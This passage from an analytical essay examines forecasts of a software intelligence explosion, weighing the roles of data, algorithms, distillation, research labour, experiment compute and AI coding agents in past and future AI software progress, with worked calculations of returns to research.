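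Ho raises a different doubt, based on studies of software progress that tried to exclude distilled models and those trained on synthetic data. These studies still found very fast progress, but they should have found much slower rates if AI-written data explained most of the gains. However, excluding these models doesn't remove the benefits of better filtering, better mixtures of sources or examples written by experts, all of which Millidge counts as data progress. Analysts also can't be sure they have excluded the right models, because developers disclose little about their training data. The studies are therefore better evidence against a large role for synthetic data than against Millidge's wider claim.

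### Crossing old data with new methods

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports almost exactly this experiment. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

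At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

However, the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from data and algorithms gives 44x, but changing both together improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Assuming both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it changes first and 52% if it changes second. The Shapley method described earlier, which averages the two orders, gives 72%. The researchers call the gains mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects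 can add in test scores without multiplying in compute.

The experiment also captures only part of the progress that forecasters want to explain. Growth of 1.57x a year is about 41% of 3x on a logarithmic scale, and about 20% of Ho's 10x. The researchers left out post-training, AI-written data and new material from experts, any of which could raise data's share. Their training runs were also about 50 million times smaller than the largest known one. Recent designs may help only in large runs, partly because they keep training stable across many thousands of chips. Filtering may matter less for the largest models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

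Other experiments give some evidence on that last point. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of differently cleaned text. Each run used about 9×10^21 FLOP, 900 times as much as the largest runs above. The average benchmark score was 40.2 with raw text, 41.2 with a mediocre cleaning strategy and 44.1 with the best strategy. The lead over raw text grew as training continued. AI systems designed the cleaning strategies, so this gain in data quality came from AI research labour.

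*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares models that process images and text and differ only in how their developers selected the training data. After an adjustment for answer length, careful selection raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points for models with 1 billion parameters, 15.6 for 2 billion and 21.2 for 4 billion. The data came from Datology, a data-curation company with an interest in the result. Neither study found that the benefit fades with scale, but both used models far smaller than frontier models.

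Studies that measure only text prediction may also miss much of the benefit of better data, because training on exam-like data raises benchmark scores much more than it improves general text prediction.

### Why the statistical split is unstable

Surveys of existing models can't easily replace these experiments. Ho and colleagues (2024) used an equation with separate time trends for the efficient use of parameters (g₁) and of data (g₂). Neither trend differs significantly from zero, though the estimates, about 0.06 a year for g₁ and 0.9 for g₂, would suggest that nearly all the progress came from more efficient use of data. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their set of models, a positive trend for parameters went with a negative one for data, and vice versa, and only the sum of the two was reliably positive.

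The likely reason is that developers enlarged models and datasets at about the same time. If loss falls faster than size alone predicts, either trend can explain the difference. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a similar method gave the opposite result for image recognition, where most innovations improved the use of compute rather than data.

A stable estimate of g₂ still wouldn't answer Millidge's question. A model can need less text because the text is better or because the algorithm learns more from the same text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation can't distinguish these cases.

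### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can make algorithms look more efficient than they are. DistilBERT is a compact version of Google's BERT language model. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and used only 3% of BERT's training compute. Ignoring the small loss of capability, that is a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

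But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT as a teacher. Someone starting from nothing would have to train both models, using 103% of BERT's compute to get a slightly weaker model. If several students share one teacher, each bears part of its cost:

| How the analyst counts BERT | Compute per student, relative to BERT | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3% | 33x |
| Shared by 100 students | 4% | 25x |
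| Shared by 10 students | 13% | 7.7x |
| Charged to one student | 103% | 0.97x |

The right row depends on the question. A company that can already use a strong model as a teacher should ignore the compute used to train it, because somebody else has already supplied that compute. The 33x is then a fair measure of how little compute the company needs to catch up. It doesn't measure how little compute the leader could have used to train the teacher.

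An analysis that covers several years can count the same compute twice. Suppose an analyst includes the teacher's training run in this year's growth of compute. Next year a student matches the teacher with 3% of the compute, and the analyst records a large gain in software. Much of that gain comes from the compute used to train the teacher. The gain also can't compound on its own, because training a second student from the same teacher brings no further gain unless the distillation method improves. If training runs stopped growing, developers would use up the compute savings available from existing teachers, and this part of measured software progress would slow.

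### Synthetic data and practice environments

Other AI-written data needs similar accounting. Suppose a company once needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain score. With AI-written data, its final training run needs only 10 units, but generating the data took another 20. The gain is 10x counting only the final training run and 3.3x counting data generation as well. If the company uses the same data for four models, each model's share of the generation compute is 5 units and the gain is 6.7x.

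These proportions are plausible. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that some people guess data generation takes around 20% of AI companies' compute. The earlier estimate put final training runs at 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A forecaster can count data generation as part of training or as part of research, but not both.

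Reinforcement learning environments are harder to classify. An environment is a practice task with a way to score the result, such as a copy of a shopping website on which the model must place an order. The environment is data, the model's attempts use compute, and the rule for learning from the scores is an algorithm. Once an environment exists, the number of attempts a developer can generate depends on its compute. The range of tasks covered depends on how many different environments people or AI systems have built.

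SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. An analyst who counted only the base model's training compute would see no growth in compute and credit the whole gain to software. Adding the reinforcement learning compute corrects part of this error. The rest of the gain depends on both the environments and the algorithm, because a model with only one of them would have learned little. Any split of the credit between them is partly a convention, as with chips and AI researchers in the first section.

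### Davidson's case that data won't stop an explosion

If data produced much of past progress, a shortage of it could weaken a software intelligence explosion. Davidson concluded in Forethought's essay that data limits would slow an explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

He isn't worried about the quantity of data because, with fixed compute, developers couldn't process ever larger datasets anyway. The explosion would have to come from systems that learn more from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

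Quality is a bigger problem because of what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts and their work. Until now, developers have mostly improved their data by bringing it closer to that ceiling. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Above the ceiling, there are no human examples left to copy, so AI systems would have to produce better ones by thinking for longer, or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson expects this to work, but more slowly.

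Davidson's other concern is that AI systems will lack training data on new methods. They learned today's research methods from millions of articles, discussions and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such material will exist for it. One paper about the new method won't be enough, because current models learn far less from each example than people do. They train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind on methods they invent themselves, until they have written a large and varied body of training material about them. He calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax.

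He argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose an explosion would otherwise take 4 months to reach somewhat superhuman AI and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With data problems, it might take 6 months and then 1.5. Each stage takes 50% longer, but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. In the research equation, such a handicap lowers the constant δ but doesn't change r, the returns to research.

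Davidson considers a case in which r rises. If data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, this has already slowed past progress by a growing amount, and the effect would stop growing once AI passed the ceiling. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely.

### Reasons to doubt the conclusion

Davidson's argument depends on the handicap staying constant, and a small, steady increase would be enough to overturn it. In the earlier example for Forethought's model, r is 1.2 and software grows 3.5% faster after each doubling of efficiency. If the lack of human data slowed research by a further 3.5% with each doubling, the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if better AI needed training problems that took longer and longer to create and check. A slowdown that grows in this way raises β instead of lowering δ, so r falls.

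The historical estimates of r may also be too high. Most of the datasets in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment are selections from the same collection of web pages, and developers can't keep improving a fixed collection indefinitely. Suppose better data accounted for two-thirds of past software progress, and those gains stopped while research effort kept growing as before. The same effort would then produce a third as much progress, and r would fall from 1.2 to 0.4. Davidson acknowledges that explosion forecasts, including his own, extrapolate gains that may owe a lot to data quality.

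Complete exhaustion is an extreme assumption, though. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Dwarkesh Podcast, says automated researchers could find many such data improvements by trial and error. The AI-designed cleaning strategies in *Data Darwinism Part II* are an early example. Davidson also notes that training data is already close to the human ceiling in many fields. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably matters less than he fears.

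Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. He told Transformer that AI research depends on unwritten knowledge, such as how to choose experiments or run a huge computing cluster. Companies could record their staff at work, but he expects the first attempts to fail and the delays to add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, says the work already depends on a small number of experts. These points mostly concern the period before AI can take over research, and Davidson agrees that data could cause significant delays then. But Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms. If he is right, the explosion itself would be slower.

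Much of the disagreement is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to produce AI that learns from as few examples as people do, or fewer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, sees little clear progress in sample efficiency in recent years and thinks AI has improved mainly through more and better data. Davidson, too, is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has increased. One reader of the essay asked whether an explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Davidson answers that AI researchers could make up for low sample efficiency with constant testing and very long reasoning. Both use computing power, which by definition barely grows during a software intelligence explosion.

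## Separating researchers from experiment compute

Better data and better algorithms both come from research, which needs people to think of improvements and chips to test them. Research labour and experiment compute have grown at different speeds and could stop growing at different times. Forecasters need to know how much each contributes to software progress to predict what would happen if AI systems supplied far more labour, or if the supply of chips levelled off.

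### The Jones model

The research equation used so far, Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β), is a version of economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the consequences with an imaginary project in which AI systems do all the research. One AI system writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI systems. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in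 both cases, but in the second the number of AI systems grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. In the example, r is about 0.63 when progress slows and 1.71 when it accelerates. In the Jones model, r = λ/β.

### Measuring r from growth rates

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but two growth rates are enough to calculate their ratio. If efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, the expression for that rate, δ R^λ A^(−β), must be constant too. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, while A^(−β) shrinks β times as fast as A grows. These changes cancel out only if

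λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

which gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Both rates are in natural logarithms, so tripling every year is a rate of 1.10.

The formula is exact only on such a steady path. If research effort starts to grow faster, efficiency responds with a delay, and the ratio understates r in the meantime. When effort triples every year, half of the remaining gap closes in about 8 months if λ is 1 and about 15 months if λ is 0.5. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that the evidence for constant software growth is weak and suggest that reasoning models may have accelerated it.

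They also doubt that the Jones model works for very rapid growth. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so in the model a large enough increase in staff produces almost unlimited progress within minutes. In reality, experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

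### Weighting people and chips

Research effort combines several inputs, so its growth is a weighted average of theirs. Leaving aside AI research labour, which the next section adds, the formula is:

growth of R = α × growth of human labour + (1−α) × growth of experiment compute

The weights are elasticities, and one way to estimate them is from a company's budget. Suppose a company spends $60 million on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers. If another dollar of compute brought more progress than another dollar of staff, the company could progress faster by shifting money to compute. A company that makes the best use of its money will therefore shift it until the last dollar brings the same progress in both uses. At that point, 1% more compute costs $0.6 million and 1% more staff costs $0.4 million, so the extra compute adds 1.5 times as much progress. The weights are therefore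 60% and 40%, the same as the shares of spending.

If managers misjudge the value of their inputs, spending shares reflect the managers' beliefs rather than the inputs' actual value. When a company can't buy as many chips as it wants, compute's share of spending understates its weight.

For OpenAI in 2024, Ho and Whitfill start from a budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a weight of 59%. Their more careful estimate, which counts only research staff, includes equity pay and defines research spending more broadly, is about 75%, and they settle on 67%.

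Epoch AI's figures for other companies are similar. Compute made up 75% of the combined spending on research compute and staff at the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025. The share was 72% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, in the first half of 2025, and at least 59% at Anthropic in all of 2025. But the staff figures include people who do no research, and the compute figures include final training runs, which belong to T rather than E.

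Excluding final training runs changes compute's weight only slightly. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for about $500 million out of $5 billion, the 10% mentioned earlier. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Removing final runs lowers compute's weight to about 70% at both Chinese companies. These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of arithmetic operations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

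The $5 billion also casts doubt on the lower estimate for OpenAI. If about $4.5 billion went to experiments and other research, compute's weight would be 87% with salaries of $700 million, though including equity pay would lower it. Compute's weight is therefore probably at least as large as labour's and may be much larger.

Ho and Whitfill take their growth rates from OpenAI's records since late 2022, in which staff grew about 2.3x a year and compute about 3.7x. Cunningham and colleagues cite broadly consistent estimates of 2–3x a year for staff at leading companies and 3.3x a year for the world's stock of AI chips.

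Spending continued to rise quickly in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for research and inference compute in all of 2025 is $6.8 billion. The 2026 total doesn't separate research from serving customers, so it can't be used to update the weights. The composition of research budgets is also changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

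### A worked example

Suppose headcount grows 2.3x a year, experiment compute grows 3.7x, and each has a weight of one half. In natural logarithms the growth rates are 0.83 and 1.31, so research effort grows at their average, 1.07, or 2.9x a year. If software grows 3x a year (1.10), r is 1.10/1.07, or about 1.0. If software grows 10x (2.30), r is about 2.2.

If half of the measured progress, on a log scale, came from training at larger scale, r falls by half, from 1.0 to 0.5 with 3x software growth and from 2.2 to 1.1 with 10x.

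When the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, only the labour part of research effort can still rise. The weighted average above corresponds to the Cobb–Douglas form, so the return to labour alone is α × r, which must exceed one in Forethought's model.

| Software growth per year | Labour's weight | r | r if half of progress came from scale | Return to labour alone, without the scale correction |
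|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10x | 1/2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3x | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10x | 1/3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Changing labour's weight from a half to a third barely affects r, because staff and compute have grown at fairly similar rates. But it reduces the return to labour alone by more than a third. At 10x software growth, that is enough to change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Even with a weight of one half, the scale correction would reduce the 1.1 to 0.5.

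Published estimates of r show the same sensitivity. Ho and Whitfill used the number of research papers to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and an earlier estimate for computer vision, cited by Forethought, is 1.4 with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. If compute's weight is two-thirds, the return to labour alone is a third of r, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6.

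Both ways of measuring effort miss outside work. Counts of language papers leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which came from computer vision. OpenAI's headcount and chips leave out academic research. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

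### How far labour can replace chips

The Cobb–Douglas form is only one assumption about how people and chips combine. Researchers with few chips might design their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, in which case labour can replace much of the missing compute. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. In the CES formula from the section on takeoff models, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

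The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and experiment compute stays fixed. Every row uses equal weights, and the first row also assumes that the company has just enough chips for its current staff.

| Relationship between labour and compute | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict complements (σ = 0) | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| Moderate complements (σ = 0.83, ρ = −0.2) | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
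| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 4.6x | 330x | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case of ρ = −0.2, in which even unlimited superhuman AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30x, though that would still be dramatic. Moderate complements and Cobb–Douglas differ little for a tenfold increase in labour, so data from a period of modest changes may not distinguish cases that diverge widely once AI takes over research.

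Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which software progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute. If labour and compute are substitutes, research effort eventually comes almost entirely from labour, and r only has to exceed one. In the Cobb–Douglas case, α × r must exceed one. If they are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling, and growth fades unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

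### Two opposite estimates

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated each company's staff, wages, research compute and the price of compute, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so how companies adjusted their budgets should show how easily they can substitute one for the other.

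The main version of the test compares compute per researcher with the ratio of wages to compute prices. It estimates σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. At that value, companies use about 28% more compute per researcher when researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute.

The other version measures experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, so what matters is how many near-frontier runs a company can afford:

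number of frontier-scale experiments = research compute ÷ training compute

This time the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In the model, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

The answers differ because the price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. They were choosing to replace labour with compute if it was getting relatively cheaper, but if the experiments they needed were getting relatively more expensive, they were paying more for something labour couldn't replace.

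The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second result could be badly wrong if that number changed. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI implies that research compute was about nine times training compute, partly because it counts only final runs as training. Being wrong about the ratio by a constant factor wouldn't affect σ, but σ would be affected if the ratio changed over time.

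Whitfill and Wu also argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate. The estimate changes completely, which would favour the version with frontier-scale experiments. But training compute also determines their figure for research compute, so it appears on both sides of the equation and the test is much less informative than it looks.

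The robustness checks mostly show the same disagreement between the two estimates. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, they are 2.30 and −0.01. However, calculating compute prices differently lowers the main estimate to 0.89, which is close to Cobb–Douglas and no longer indicates substitutes. The evidence for strong substitution is therefore weaker than the original standard error suggests.

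### When compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* avoids the problem of substitution because, as described earlier, it leaves out research labour. Its equation for time horizons is:

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experiment compute)

The 0.45 is the elasticity of time horizon to compute, as reported earlier. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

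With r at 0.95, a standard decomposition would credit about 51% of this progress to compute and 49% to software. In this model the software share also depends on compute, so slower compute growth threatens progress from both sources.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, the slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If training compute also has diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

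Including human researchers only slightly reduces the effect of slower compute growth. In an appendix, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, but its source, Ho and Whitfill, gives that weight to compute. Correcting this would bring the result closer to 50%. In the worked example above, with equal weights, 3x software growth and unchanged hiring, halving compute growth reduces effective compute growth by 41%.

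The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so its forecasts are no evidence against one.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

In response to the compute objection, Forethought argues that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past. If software efficiency doubles, researchers can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute, so they can run twice as many on the same chips.

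This would change the condition for acceleration. Each doubling of efficiency would double both AI labour and the number of experiments, so research effort would double. The full value of r would then apply instead of the return to labour alone. With equal weights and 10x software growth, the figure would be 2.2 instead of 1.1. A forecaster who uses the higher figure has to check that no other part of the model already includes the saving.

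Whitfill and Wu explain why the saving might not help. If OpenAI spends nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs, it can afford nine experiments the size of its final runs. A better algorithm makes both the final model and the experimental models more capable, but OpenAI can still afford only nine experiments of that size. Repeating last year's experiments more cheaply helps only if researchers can still learn from them, and the value of an innovation whose benefit depends on scale may not show up in small runs.

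Much therefore depends on how well researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable enough, a company can run a thousand times as many as it could at full scale. Compute would still be a bottleneck, because the number of these experiments can't grow while compute stays fixed. AI researchers could ease it by learning to predict from smaller and smaller experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they must.

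### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from existing data. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much software progress each group makes. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies vary both the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

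Suppose a manager expects 1.2x progress from doubling the researchers and 1.4x from doubling the compute. Under Cobb–Douglas, the separate gains multiply, so doubling both should give about 1.7x. A higher estimate from the manager would suggest that researchers and compute are complements, and a lower one would suggest that they are substitutes. These estimates are only opinions, but managers who decide every week whether to hire or buy chips may be better informed than outside analysts.

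Directly testing whether frontier-scale experiments are needed is much harder. It requires at least one training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford, and they would have to use chips that could otherwise train their next model.

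## Adding the research done by AI

The previous section counted only people as research labour. But developers now also use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, so the research index R needs a term for the agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays a day for each researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But an hour of agent time is rarely worth an hour of a researcher's time, and modellers convert between the two in different ways.

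### Three ways to represent AI labour

Davidson's and METR's models use the share of research tasks that AI can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates a similar share for the company's own work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had its AI model, Claude, rate how far AI had taken over each kind of task. In August Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

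If AI had taken over that 26% completely, people would have 1/(1−0.26), or 1.35, times as much time for each remaining task. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise the AI, or larger, because AI also collaborates on most of the other tasks. The share of tasks also doesn't measure quality or speed, so an agent that does a day's work in a minute raises it as much as one that takes the whole day.

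Cunningham and colleagues instead treat AI systems as extra workers and adjust their number for quality:

N = K × C^γ

K is the inference compute used for research, C is the capability of the AI workers, and γ is how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. The researchers define C as e^ECI, so each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies C by 2.72. Earlier studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on this scale, so one extra ECI point is worth as much as having 16% to 35% more AI workers.

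This formula assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always match a stronger one. With γ at 0.3, 20 copies of one model do as much research as one copy of a model that scores ten points higher. That may be realistic for routine programming, but it is much less plausible for research taste, since 20 people who choose poor experiments can't replace one who chooses good ones. The assumption also fails for any task the weaker model can't do at all.

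Measuring AI's contribution as uplift in researchers' output requires no theory of how AI helps. A team of L people with an uplift of 2x counts as 2L people. But uplift leaves out research that AI does without a person, and one measurement doesn't show how much the next model will add. Measured uplift also depends on which tasks analysts look at. People use AI for many tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand, and a huge speed-up on those adds little research.

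### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The first section gave a condition for accelerating progress, a total elasticity above one. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three terms:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Both responses are elasticities. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and chips and staff stay fixed, multiplying that 1% by the last term gives the rise in capability, and multiplying the rise in capability by the middle term gives the rise in research effort. The returns to research, r, convert that effort into a further rise in efficiency. If the further rise is more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates without more chips or staff.

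In the research equation, the total elasticity is (1−β) + λ × (the two responses multiplied together). Subtracting 1−β from both sides of the condition and dividing by β gives the product above, because r = λ/β.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

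They have almost no evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × (unknown term) > 1

The unknown term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by that much.

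For a rough comparison, the researchers use the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and 4x at the end. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic staff who used another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, each point brought about 9% more output, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have required an uplift of nearly 12x.

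Even 9% is too high for research effort as a whole, because it applies to the researchers' own output, and their labour is only one input to research. If human labour has a weight of one half, a 4x uplift doubles research effort, an increase of about 4% per point.

The formula for extra workers offers another check. Its middle term is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. To reach the threshold, this share would have to be just over half if γ is 0.3, and even 100% would not quite be enough if γ is 0.15. No company publishes the share, but it is no longer negligible. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day in October, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days.

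### How easily the verdict changes

If software efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x, and research effort still triples, r rises to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if half of the measured software progress came from training at larger scale, r halves and the threshold returns to about 15%.

The table shows the product of the three terms for each case. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product is above one.

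| Software growth per year | r | Threshold per ECI point | Product if a point adds 9% | Product if a point adds 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3x, half from scale | 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10x, half from scale | 1.05 | 15% | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The only case above one probably counts some AI labour twice. Ho's estimate of 10x, from February 2026, covers a period when AI was already helping with research, but the threefold growth in effort excludes that help. This makes r too high, and the middle term then adds AI's help again. The double counting could matter a great deal. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If AI labour had a weight of 10%, a 100-fold increase in its compute would by itself raise research effort 1.6x.

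The 6.5 may also be too high. It comes from a regression across many models, a method that tends to count some of the software's effect as an effect of compute. If the true figure were 4, the threshold with r at 1 would be 25%.

However, a recent change may not show up in an average over 16 points. For example, uplift could rise from 1x to 1.5x over the first 12 points and from 1.5x to 4x over the last four. The average increase would still be 9% per point, but the increase over the last four would be 28% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing. They conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

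### Evidence on uplift

Most uplift figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2026 survey of technical workers, the answers implied an uplift of 1.4x to 2x, well below the 4x from Anthropic's staff. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

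METR also reviewed Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. It criticised the small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so these flaws could have led Anthropic to underestimate uplift, whereas the programmers in the trial overestimated it.

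OpenAI asked its staff a more concrete question about how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer among 101 respondents was 40%. If the remaining 60% could match the full team with the agents' help, the uplift would be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. But the trade was hypothetical, and managers might answer differently if they had to lose real colleagues.

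In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with records of completed tasks, which don't depend on anyone's impression of speed. According to The Rundown AI, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed unaided rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

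How much time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long its results take to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's version takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failure. At a success rate of 23%, delegating takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, which saves about 6% of the time. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours and saves 29%. But if checking takes an hour and a half, delegating wastes time even at the higher rate.

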